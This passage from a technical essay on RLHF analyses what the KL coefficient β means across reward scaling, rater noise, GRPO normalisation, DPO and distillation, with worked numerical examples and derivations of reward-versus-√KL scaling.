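Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead used a calibration phase in which they gave a person a known reward function, asked for feedback that served it, and chose the b that best predicted the answers. Four calibration rewards with five queries each were enough for a useful estimate. In simulated navigation tasks, the fitted b gave reward estimates about as good as those from the true b, and much better than those from the common default of b = 1 when the simulated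 person was very noisy. Overestimating b did more damage than underestimating it, because the probability that the model assigns to a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed b rises, so the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward. They also suggest estimating b without a known reward, by averaging over the possible rewards. That requires a prior over rewards, whose scale then sets the unit.

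Their warning carries over to RLHF only in part. Their learner chose from 1,000 fixed candidate reward functions, so it could not rescale the rewards to compensate for a wrong b, as a neural reward model can. If a developer assumes b = 2 instead of 1, the neural model's fitted scores halve, its predicted choices stay the same, and the same β then gives half as many nats. A developer who wants to interpret β in terms of raters' odds does not need to know b, because the r fitted with the usual b = 1 already includes b. Knowing b matters for keeping the update constant in terms of utility when the raters change.

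### Raters who disagree

So far b has described how erratic one rater is, but reward models usually learn from many raters at once. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, the reward model is fit to the pooled win probability, which is the average of the individual raters' probabilities. The log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Suppose half the raters prefer y1 95% of the time and the other half click at random. The pooled preference is 72.5%, a gap of 0.97 points, whereas the two groups' log-odds average 1.47. However good y1 becomes, the pooled preference cannot exceed 75%, which caps the gap for that pair at 1.1 points.

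Differences of taste also shrink the score gaps. If half the raters prefer y1 90% of the time and the other half prefer y2 90% of the time, the pooled split is even and the comparison carries zero nats. Dong and colleagues also describe a cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. Three equal groups of perfectly consistent raters can produce it, with the rankings y1-y2-y3, y2-y3-y1 and y3-y1-y2. Each comparison alone would give a gap of 0.69 points, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score, and the posterior equals the reference model at every β, even though no rater is indifferent.

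The scale of a pooled reward therefore measures agreement among raters as much as each rater's reliability. Two recent papers try to separate the sources of noise.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own b. A language model estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned, and a logistic formula turns a high estimate into a b near 0 and a low one into a b near 1. They tested this on questions with a known correct answer and a typical biased answer, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, the model trained this way chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against 42.4% for the same model before tuning. Models trained with a fixed b of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9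 or 1, or with a random b for each question, chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time.

The fixed values failed because a constant b rescales the scores without changing their order, and three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. The correct answer can overtake it only if the comparisons in its favour have, on average, more than three times the b of the others. The method therefore depends on how well the judge that sets b detects the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-b baseline. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by one point at most. Only 21 test questions remained in the second dataset, too few to establish a gain over the untuned model. Horter and colleagues did not use real raters, and they acknowledge that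 letting a language model discount people's choices risks paternalism.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, calibrates each rater instead of each comparison. The data come mainly from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj fits a straight line for each of 1,394 raters, with a slope that converts reward points into rating points and an offset for the rater's generosity. Because a line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, the method pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly when the rater's own estimate is noisier. The typical error in predicting new ratings fell 8.58%, from 25.52 points with one shared line to 23.33. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, it fell 9.66%. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order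 of the scores.

Only part of this gain is relevant to β. Raj found that most of it came from the offsets and appeared even when the rewards were shuffled at random. A constant added to all of a rater's scores cancels out of the posterior. The slope affects the scale, but it is not b, because a rater who uses the whole range from 0 to 100 has a steep slope even if the ratings are erratic. Estimating b would require comparing the slope with the scatter of that rater's scores around the line.

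### When does the trained model reproduce the raters' choices?

If 70% of raters prefer y1 to y2, a developer might want the model to write y1 in 70% of the cases where it writes one of the two. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. Their matching model writes each response y with probability exp(r(x,y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses, which is Luce's rule applied to the fitted reward. The reward-tilted posterior equals this distribution when β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. No real language model gives every response the same probability, so standard RLHF fails to match preferences even with a perfect reward model.

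Suppose the reference model writes y2 nine times as often as y1. At β = 1, the raters' 7 to 3 odds in favor of y1 raise its share to only 21%. At β = 0.1, its share is 99.8%. A β of about 0.28 would match the raters' 70%, but a pair with different prior odds would need a different coefficient, so no single β matches the raters on every pair.

The prior odds are usually far more lopsided than nine to one. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one response was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1. They call it "preference collapse" when a lopsided prior makes the trained model almost entirely ignore a minority's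 preference. A small β can have the same effect with an even prior. At β = 0.1, a 70% preference becomes more than 99%.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is exactly 1. The optimum is then the matching distribution, which does not depend on the reference model. In practice, this brought back the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues saw without a KL penalty. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose to about 2,340, compared with 7 for standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability, and used the KL penalty for the rest.

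This version came closer to the raters' frequencies. The divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models' preferences still differed substantially from the reward model's, and the Llama model's responses more than doubled, from 108 to 254 tokens.

Dropping the reference model causes another problem, which Pitis illustrates with paraphrases. If every text starts out equally likely, an idea with ten possible wordings gets ten times the probability of an equally good idea with one. The reward-tilted posterior instead multiplies the reference model's total probability for both ideas by the same factor, so extra wordings matter only as much as they did in the reference model.

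Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the split in raters' preferences only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 30% of raters choose the wrong answer to a factual question, a matching model gives that answer 30% of the time. A smaller β does better because it lets the majority's evidence accumulate. If the question is which dish a restaurant should add to its menu, the same small β eliminates a legitimate minority preference. The Bradley–Terry fit assigns a gap of 0.85 points in both cases, so the raters' noise can define a nat but can't determine how many nats a comparison should count for.

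## Why does the same coefficient mean different things in different runs?

Many training runs rescale the reward, sometimes in a line of code that looks harmless, so two runs with the same β can give very different weight to the same evidence.

### Only the ratio matters

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c and multiplies β by c too. The objective becomes

E_π[c·r] − c·β·KL(π‖π_ref) = c·J(π).

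Multiplying both the reward r and the coefficient β by the same constant c > 0 multiplies every model's J by c, so the best model stays the same. The posterior is also unchanged, because exp(c·r/(c·β)) = exp(r/β). A reward with scores ten times larger therefore needs a β ten times larger to give the same target.

Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the posterior, even if the constant differs between prompts. A constant k(x) multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by exp(k(x)/β), and it multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels. A reward model that scores all answers to easy questions highly therefore gives the same posterior as one that centres each question's scores on zero, provided the score differences between answers to the same question are the same.

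If the code multiplies the rewards for each prompt x by a factor c(x) and leaves β alone, the effective coefficient for that prompt is β/c(x). When c(x) varies between prompts, no single change to β can undo the scaling. Multiplying both the reward and β by the same constant c keeps the optimum the same but makes the gradients c times larger. Plain gradient descent then takes steps c times as long, so the scaled and unscaled runs can end with different policies.

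### A coefficient without units

The reward's spread divided by β stays the same when the reward and β are multiplied by the same factor. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the reference model's responses to a prompt (σ with an argument, as in σ(z), is still the logistic function). Then σ/β is the number of nats by which the update favours a response one standard deviation above the average over an average one. In the earlier three-response example, σ is 0.67, so σ/β is 0.67 at β = 1 and 6.7 at β = 0.1. If two teams both use β = 0.05, but one reward has a σ of 0.5 and the other a σ of 4, then σ/β is 10 nats for the first team and 80 for the second.

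The ratio σ/β also gives a first estimate of the optimum's KL divergence from the reference model. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) derive the leading term of this divergence for verdicts of correct or incorrect. With a raw reward of 1 or 0 and a pass rate of p, the term is p(1−p)/(2β²). If the developer rescales the reward to a standard deviation of 1, it is 1/(2β²), whatever the pass rate. Both equal half the square of σ/β, since the variance of the raw reward is p(1−p).

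The estimate is good only when the reward has no long tail. Suppose one response in 10,000 has reward 1 and the rest have 0. Then σ is 0.01, and at β = 0.1 the ratio is 0.1, so we would expect a negligible update. But the rare response's reward divided by β is 10 nats, which raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.69 in the posterior. The KL divergence is 5.7 nats, compared with 0.005 from the leading term.

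### What sets the scale of a learned reward

The first reason is that the raters' noise can differ, even between tasks within one project. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among the same four options as their hired labellers, they agreed with the labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

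The amount of data and the length of training also affect the size of the reward gaps. Reward models commonly start with a random final layer, so their initial gaps are unrelated to the raters' log-odds, and training moves the gaps towards those log-odds. With few comparisons, stopping early or penalising large weights tends to leave the gaps too small. Overfitting makes them too large. If raters judge each pair only once, a network that memorises the labels fits them as if the raters were perfectly consistent, and the gaps keep widening. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

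Some developers replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin loss, max(0, m − gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. It penalises a pair only when the gap is smaller than the margin m. Doubling m and every score doubles the loss and leaves the best ranking unchanged, so the scale of the scores depends on the developer's choice of m and has no fixed relation to the raters' odds.

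### Normalising the reward

Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses, to keep its scale consistent during training. In some experiments they collected new labels as the language model changed and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting with a new random final layer. Without normalisation, the same β could have meant a different strength of update after each retraining.

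With σ fixed at 1, σ/β is 1/β, so a reader can compare coefficients across reward models, but only approximately, because the variance is calculated over all prompts and responses together. Differences in average score between prompts don't affect the posterior, but they add to this variance. If they account for three quarters of it, the standard deviation within a prompt is only 0.5, and the evidence is half as strong as it would be with a standard deviation of 1.

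Normalising the reward discards the rater unit. If the careful and hurried rating teams from the earlier example differ only in reliability, their normalised rewards are identical, so the same β gives both teams' judgments equal weight. The problem is worst when the raters barely distinguish the responses. At β = 0.1, a reward with a raw σ of 0.1 carries one nat per standard deviation, and normalising it raises this to ten nats without any new evidence.

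A developer who wants to compare coefficients across runs and keep the rater unit can leave the reward in its fitted scale and publish its standard deviation, σ, next to β. Normalising the reward loses no information if the developer records the original σ.

Runs with the same σ/β have the same target but can end with different results. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so they used a controller in some experiments.

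### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method for training reasoning models, rescales the reward separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. If an automatic check gives a reward of 1 to correct responses and 0 to incorrect ones, and a fraction p of the group passes, then σ = √(p(1−p)). Correct responses score (1−p)/σ and incorrect ones −p/σ, so the gap between them is 1/σ instead of 1. The table shows the effect at β = 0.1.

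| Share of the group that passes | σ | Gap between right and wrong | Effective β | Nats per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.040 | 25 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.6 | 0.022 | 46 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.010 | 100 |

The values for 80%, 95% and 99% match those for 20%, 5% and 1%, because σ is symmetric around one half. A correct answer therefore counts for several times as many nats on a very hard or very easy prompt as on one of medium difficulty, even though the checker is equally reliable on all of them.

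Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call β·σ the "effective regularisation constant". They note that σ shrinks as the model settles on one answer, so the penalty loses weight as training succeeds. For a question with two possible answers, they show that with very large groups the final probability of the better answer depends on β and on its probability under the reference model, but not on how much higher its reward is. Suppose the better answer has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward advantage of 0.01, and β is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library when they wrote. The reward-tilted posterior raises its probability to about 0.12, while their formula for GRPO gives more than 0.99. Part of the difference arises because the gradient of GRPO's penalty matches that of a KL divergence averaged over the reference model's responses instead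 of the trained model's.

Group size also matters. In a group of eight, the most lopsided mixed result is one pass or one failure, which gives a gap of 3.0. A gap of 4.6 requires a group of twenty. If all the answers pass or all fail, σ is zero and GRPO sets every score to zero, so the reward has no effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight are unanimous. Over 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, 44% of groups are unanimous. Their analysis leaves out the KL term, but in GRPO that term is a separate part of the loss, so it still pulls the model towards the reference when a group is unanimous.

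Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which returns the gap between right and wrong answers to 1 on every prompt, and DAPO discards groups in which every answer got the same reward. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO with the same β at least doubles the effective coefficient when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because their standard deviation is then at most one half. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories with a language-model approach, describes this problem. Unsafe groups had more varied rewards, so GRPO gave them less weight, and the team wanted to remove the division for that reason. Removing it alone would have let the KL term dominate, so they divided by a fixed constant instead and did not have to retune β.

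The effect of β also depends on where the code applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) distinguishes between including it in the reward and adding it as a separate term in the loss, as GRPO does. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward before the division by the group's standard deviation, the division scales both by the same factor, and β keeps its size relative to the reward. But when every response in a group earns the same reward, only the penalty varies, and the division scales that variation to a standard deviation of 1, however small it was. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues against this placement more generally, because group normalisation makes the effective objective a curved function of the pass rate, so including the penalty beforehand distorts the objective by an amount that varies with each prompt.

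### Adding or averaging over tokens

The second common rescaling concerns the KL term. The log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) of a response is a sum over its tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which each token has its own penalty and the reward arrives once, at the end of the response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same setup. The per-token penalties add up to the KL divergence in the objective J.

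If the code averages the per-token KL terms instead of summing them, it divides the penalty by the number of tokens T but leaves the reward unchanged, so the effective coefficient is β/T. For a 200-token response, a setting of 0.05 becomes 0.00025, and one point of reward offsets 4,000 nats of KL instead of 20. The same setting becomes 0.001 for a 50-token response and 0.000025 for a 2,000-token one, so a model that writes long responses is penalized far less for each nat of KL.

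Many implementations compute a loss for each token, with the response's reward score attached to all of them, and then take the mean. This divides both the reward and penalty terms by the response length T, which changes the size of the step but not the balance between them. The balance does change if one term is summed and the other is averaged. The formula in *C-GRPO* (2026), a recent variant of GRPO, sums the log-probabilities over tokens in the reward term and multiplies β by a "per-token estimator" of the divergence. If the code averages that estimator over the response, the effective β is the stated β divided by T.

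A reported KL divergence can also be per token or per response. A KL of 0.5 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 200-token response, so a reader who mistakes 0.5 for the total would think the model had barely moved.

### The coefficient in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the posterior and solves for the reward:

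r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Let Δ be log(π/π_ref) for the response the rater chose minus log(π/π_ref) for the one they rejected. Training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses by Δ nats. The log Z(x) terms cancel in the reward difference, leaving β·Δ. The Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice is then σ(β·Δ), and DPO minimises −log σ(β·Δ).

DPO has no separate reward model whose scale could be lost, and the best-fitting Δ is the raters' log-odds divided by β, as in the posterior. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that β "serves as an inverse temperature of a binary classifier". β divides the reward in the posterior but multiplies the log-ratio in DPO's model of the raters.

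*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's β has several roles. One confusion is statistical, because if the KL coefficient applies to the response's true utility and the raters have rationality b, β is the product of the KL coefficient and b. A β of 0.1 could mean a KL coefficient of 0.1 with b = 1, or 0.05 with b = 2, and we can't tell which from the comparisons.

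Kruzhilov is mainly concerned with how β changes training. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude β·σ(−β·Δ). At the start, the model equals the reference model, so Δ is 0 and the magnitude is β/2. Halving β doubles the Δ that training should reach but halves the initial gradient. With a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps, the smaller β can leave the model closer to the reference.

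To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on the public preference dataset HelpSteer3, using plain stochastic gradient descent at one learning rate. The gradient at the first step was proportional to β to within about 2%. The table gives the average Δ and the divergence on held-out data for some of the coefficients, each taken at the point in training with the lowest validation error.

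| β | Mean Δ (nats) | KL from reference (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.01 |

For β of 0.0025 or more, a larger β gives a smaller divergence, as the KL reading predicts. Below 0.0025, the divergence grows with β. Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which learning on a pair stops once the slope falls below a tolerance τ. If β is at most 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the policy never leaves the reference. The largest Δ occurs at a β of about 4.6τ. The curve fits the measurements well, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, so the fit doesn't test the model independently.

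The DPO loss is also a poor guide for picking β, because it depends on β and Δ only through their product, so a run with half the β and twice the Δ has the same loss. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared β = 0.01 with β = 0.02 at half the learning rate. After the first pass through the data, the validation losses never differed by more than 0.005, but the model with the smaller β was about three times as far from the reference. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed tenfold in divergence.

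Most developers would not see the reversed relation at ordinary settings because they use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size and so cancels the factor of β. The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a stabilising constant in the denominator dominates. In Kruzhilov's runs with AdamW, models hardly changed when trained at a β of 0.000001 or less, which is far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

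The proposed remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β)·log((1 + e^(−β·Δ))/2).

This loss has the same optimum for every positive β, and its slope at the start is always 1/2. Kruzhilov ran it with the learning rate adjusted to match the steps of ordinary DPO, and the two gave closely matching results, with no significant difference in benchmark scores over eight seeds. This was expected, since the new loss is meant to separate two settings, not to train a better model. As β goes to zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, which rewards increasing Δ without limit, and runs at exactly zero were less stable. All the experiments fine-tuned small adapter modules on models of about three to four billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to full-scale training.

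### Reading the ratio from two checkpoints

The formula that DPO starts from also implies that the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt. Lee and colleagues use this to estimate what a slightly different β would have produced, without another training run. They move the trained model's scores for each next token slightly further from the reference model's, or slightly closer.

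A method called Direct On-Policy Distillation uses the log-ratio to pass on what one model has learned to another. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run reinforcement learning on a small "teacher" model, where it is cheap, and keep copies from before and after. They then train a larger student to maximise the teacher's log-ratio minus α times the student's KL divergence from its own starting point. The ideal student is

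π*(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/(α·β)),

where π_S is the student before training, r is the teacher's reward and β is the teacher's coefficient. The student behaves as if it had trained on the teacher's reward directly, with a coefficient of α·β.

Nobody can recover r or β from the two copies. If the teacher's training shifted the log-odds between two responses by 3 nats, the reward gap could have been 3 points at β = 1 or 0.3 points at β = 0.1. Feng and colleagues conclude that no single α can suit every pair of teacher and student. In tests with several fixed values, the best α differed between pairs.

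The log-ratio is already in nats, so α has a definite meaning even though β does not. At α = 1 the student's odds shift by as many nats as the teacher's did, and at α = 2 by half as many. Copying the teacher's shift does not show whether the evidence justified it. The log-ratio also gives the exact r/β only if the teacher reached its optimum. The practical method is an approximation, because it scores only the student's most likely candidate tokens, each by its immediate log-ratio.

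Feng and colleagues adjust α during training with a rule that uses only the sign of the average log-ratio. After each batch, they average the log-ratio over the tokens the student is likely to write, weighted by the student's probabilities. They raise α by 1% if the average is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative, so multiplying every log-ratio by ten would not change these decisions. The size of the log-ratios still matters because α must stay between 0.5 and 2.5. A teacher with log-ratios ten times larger would need an α ten times larger for the same update, which would exceed the upper limit.

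In their runs, the rule brought the average back towards zero. They argue that a large average in either direction is a warning sign, since it can mean that the student is producing text to which both copies of the teacher assign low probability, where the log-ratio is mostly noise. The method worked on students that were already better than the teacher. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained teacher scored 51.3% and a seven-billion-parameter student scored 56.7%. Direct imitation of the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while training on the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%.

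## How far does a given coefficient move the model?

The ratio σ/β roughly estimates how far the posterior lies from the reference model, but the estimate holds only for weak updates. Calculating how the posterior changes as β falls, from the reference model to the top-scoring response, shows where the estimate fails and explains a regularity that researchers have seen in training runs.

### Reward and KL along the path

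The algebra is simpler in terms of the inverse temperature λ = 1/β, which is 0 at the reference model and grows as the update strengthens. For one prompt, the normaliser is

Z(λ) = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r(y)).

Write E_λ[r] and Var_λ(r) for the mean and variance of the reward under the posterior at λ. Differentiating log Z multiplies each term of the sum by r and divides the whole by Z, which gives the mean reward:

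d(log Z)/dλ = E_λ[r].

Differentiating once more gives the mean of r² minus the square of the mean, so

dE_λ[r]/dλ = Var_λ(r).

For the divergence, note that the log-ratio between the posterior and the reference model is λ·r − log Z for each response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) averages this over the posterior to get

KL = λ·E_λ[r] − log Z.

The derivative of the right-hand side is E_λ[r] + λ·Var_λ(r) − E_λ[r], and the first and last terms cancel:

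dKL/dλ = λ·Var_λ(r).

The variance measures how much reward still differs among responses sampled from the posterior. While it is large, a small cut in β shifts a lot of probability. Once nearly all the responses have the same reward, further cuts change almost nothing.

Dividing one rate by the other gives dE_λ[r]/dKL = 1/λ = β. Along the path of posteriors, one more nat of divergence raises the mean reward by β points, the same amount that the objective subtracts for it. Dymetman also shows, for bounded rewards, that no other distribution reaches the same mean reward with a smaller divergence. The path is therefore a frontier, and any real training run lies on or below it.

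### Gaussian rewards

Suppose that the reference model's rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(λr) and rescaling gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre at m + λσ². The variance never changes, so both rates are easy to add up from 0 to λ:

gain in mean reward = λσ²

KL = λ²σ²/2.

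Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. Eliminating λ leaves a relation between the two in which β does not appear:

gain = σ·√(2·KL).

The gain is σ/β standard deviations. A gain of one standard deviation requires half a nat of KL divergence, and a gain of ten requires 50 nats.

These numbers are easier to judge by comparison with best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model generates n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, with equality when the rewards have a continuous distribution. The table gives the n that matches each posterior's KL.

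| σ/β (also the gain in standard deviations) | KL (nats) | n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 240 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 730,000 |
| 10 | 50 | about 10^22 |

Best-of-n raises the reward slightly less than the posterior does at the same KL. The best of 19 Gaussian draws averages 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2 for the posterior. If the reward is normalised to σ = 1, setting β = 0.1 gives a target about as selective as picking the best of 10^22 responses. Nobody can sample enough text to check that a reward is still Gaussian that far from its mean.

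### A limit on every method

For Gaussian rewards, no training method can gain more than σ·√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. In the present notation, it starts from the fact that no model's J can exceed β·log Z. Substituting log Z = λm + λ²σ²/2 and rearranging gives, for any model and any positive λ,

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

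The inequality holds for every λ, including λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where the right-hand side reaches its minimum of σ·√(2·KL).

Mroueh extends the limit to every reward whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Here σ is a constant large enough to cover the tails, and it can be larger than the standard deviation. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit, although a reference model with a heavier upper tail of rewards would raise it. For such tails, the limit gains an extra term proportional to the KL.

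The behaviour can be quite different when rewards have an exponential tail. Suppose the share of responses with a reward above t is exp(−t/c), so the mean and the standard deviation are both c. The average of exp(λr) is then 1/(1 − cλ), which grows without limit as β falls towards c. At β = 2c the gain is c and the KL is 0.31 nats. At β = 1.11c the gain is 9c and the KL is 6.7 nats, while σ·√(2·KL) is only 3.7c. At β = c or below, Z is infinite and the objective has no optimum. Any real model with a length limit has a highest possible reward, so an optimum always exists, but a modest cut in β near c would still move the model far into the tail.

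### The straight line in training runs

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted each model's reward against the square root of its KL divergence during training. Each run's points fell close to a straight line, most clearly when the reward model had 52 billion parameters, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then plotted their own curves against √KL. Korbak and colleagues listed the linear relationship between reward and √KL among the findings that the Bayesian view had yet to explain.

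The Gaussian posterior produces such a line, with a gain of √2·σ·√KL, so the slope depends only on σ, the spread of rewards under the reference model. The line stays straight when averaged over prompts with different spreads, because the same λ applies to every prompt. In that case σ is the root-mean-square spread. Parallel lines would mean the reward has about the same spread for small models as for large ones. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given KL. The limit above supports this guess when the tails are no heavier than Gaussian and the line has the maximum slope.

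But the points on these lines cannot be posteriors for the coefficient the team used. They set β to 0.001, and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 reward points. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. If σ were 1, the posterior at that coefficient would be 500,000 nats from the reference model. At 25 nats, one more nat would still add 0.14 reward points, 140 times the added penalty.

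The explanation therefore has to assume that a partly trained model is always close to the posterior for some larger coefficient, which shrinks as training continues. An idealised form of training meets this condition exactly. In this form, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(s·r), where s is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t steps the reference model's probabilities have been multiplied by exp(s·t·r) and rescaled, so the model is the posterior at λ = s·t. Real training changes network weights instead of separate probabilities, so raising the probability of one response also changes others. Its gradients also come from noisy samples.

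Bai and colleagues offered an explanation that needs fewer assumptions. For a small enough change in the model, the reward changes in proportion to the change, while the KL grows with its square. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL for any direction of change that raises the reward. This argument implies a straight line but doesn't give its slope, and it seems to fail for large changes. At a KL of 25 nats, a typical response from the trained model is about 7 × 10^10 times as likely under that model as under the reference model.

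The two explanations can agree if the change is small at each token. For example, 25 nats spread over 200 tokens is 0.125 nats per token. If the reward is roughly a sum of many small, independent contributions from the tokens, it is close to Gaussian, and the small-change argument applies to each token separately.

The slope of the line can help show which explanation is right, though its straightness alone cannot. One can estimate σ by scoring samples from the reference model. If the rewards are Gaussian and the slope is close to √2·σ, training is following the path of posteriors. A smaller slope means part of the divergence comes from changes that do not raise the reward.

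### The three responses again

The earlier example, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, is far from Gaussian and has a variance of 0.45. The table compares its exact posteriors with the Gaussian formulas. The last column gives σ·√(2·KL), computed from the exact KL.

| β | Gain, exact | Gain, λσ² | KL, exact (nats) | KL, λ²σ²/2 (nats) | σ·√(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
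| 2 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.30 | 22.5 | 1.44 |

The formulas give values that are somewhat too low at first because the reward variance rises from 0.45 in the reference model to 0.62 at β = 1. The variance then falls to 0.39 at β = 0.5 and to almost zero at β = 0.1, because almost all of the posterior's probability is on C by then. The Gaussian formula assumes the variance stays at 0.45, so at β = 0.1 it predicts a KL of 22.5 nats, while the true value is 2.3.

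The KL of a posterior cannot exceed minus the log of the best response's probability under the reference model. For C this limit is −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats. If several responses tie for the top reward, the limit depends on their combined probability, which is the pass rate when responses are graded only as correct or incorrect. With a learned reward, the best possible response may be a single text of several hundred tokens, and the limit could be hundreds of nats, so it has little effect at ordinary settings.

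Reward and √KL stay nearly proportional in the table even at β = 0.1, where the separate formulas for gain and KL are badly wrong. So the relation between reward and KL is much less sensitive to the shape of the reward distribution than the relation between either of them and β. A straight line of reward against √KL doesn't show that β²·KL will equal σ²/2.

The exact gain is also slightly above the last column (0.56 against 0.52 for β = 1). This doesn't violate the limit. C is rare and has a high reward, so the constant has to be larger than the standard deviation of 0.67 to cover the tail. For any reward in an interval of width R, a constant of R/2 is enough. Here R/2 is 1, which makes the limit 0.77 at β = 1.

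### Does training reach the posterior?

Ziegler and colleagues found direct evidence that training can stop short of the optimum. Using a 124-million-parameter model, they compared reward at the same KL and found that their trained models got less than the estimated optimum, so the shortfall was not simply a matter of moving less far. Longer training mostly closed the gap.

Ziegler and colleagues could make this comparison only at moderate divergences. Estimating a posterior that is K nats away takes roughly e^K samples, because the responses it favours appear about once in every e^K samples from the reference model. Ten nats takes about 22,000 samples and twenty takes almost 500 million. The trained models kept gaining reward at larger divergences, where the team could no longer calculate the optimum. Instead of training a model, Aouad and colleagues exactly reweighted 8,192 stored responses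 for each test prompt. The divergence therefore cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which it reaches when all the weight is on one response.

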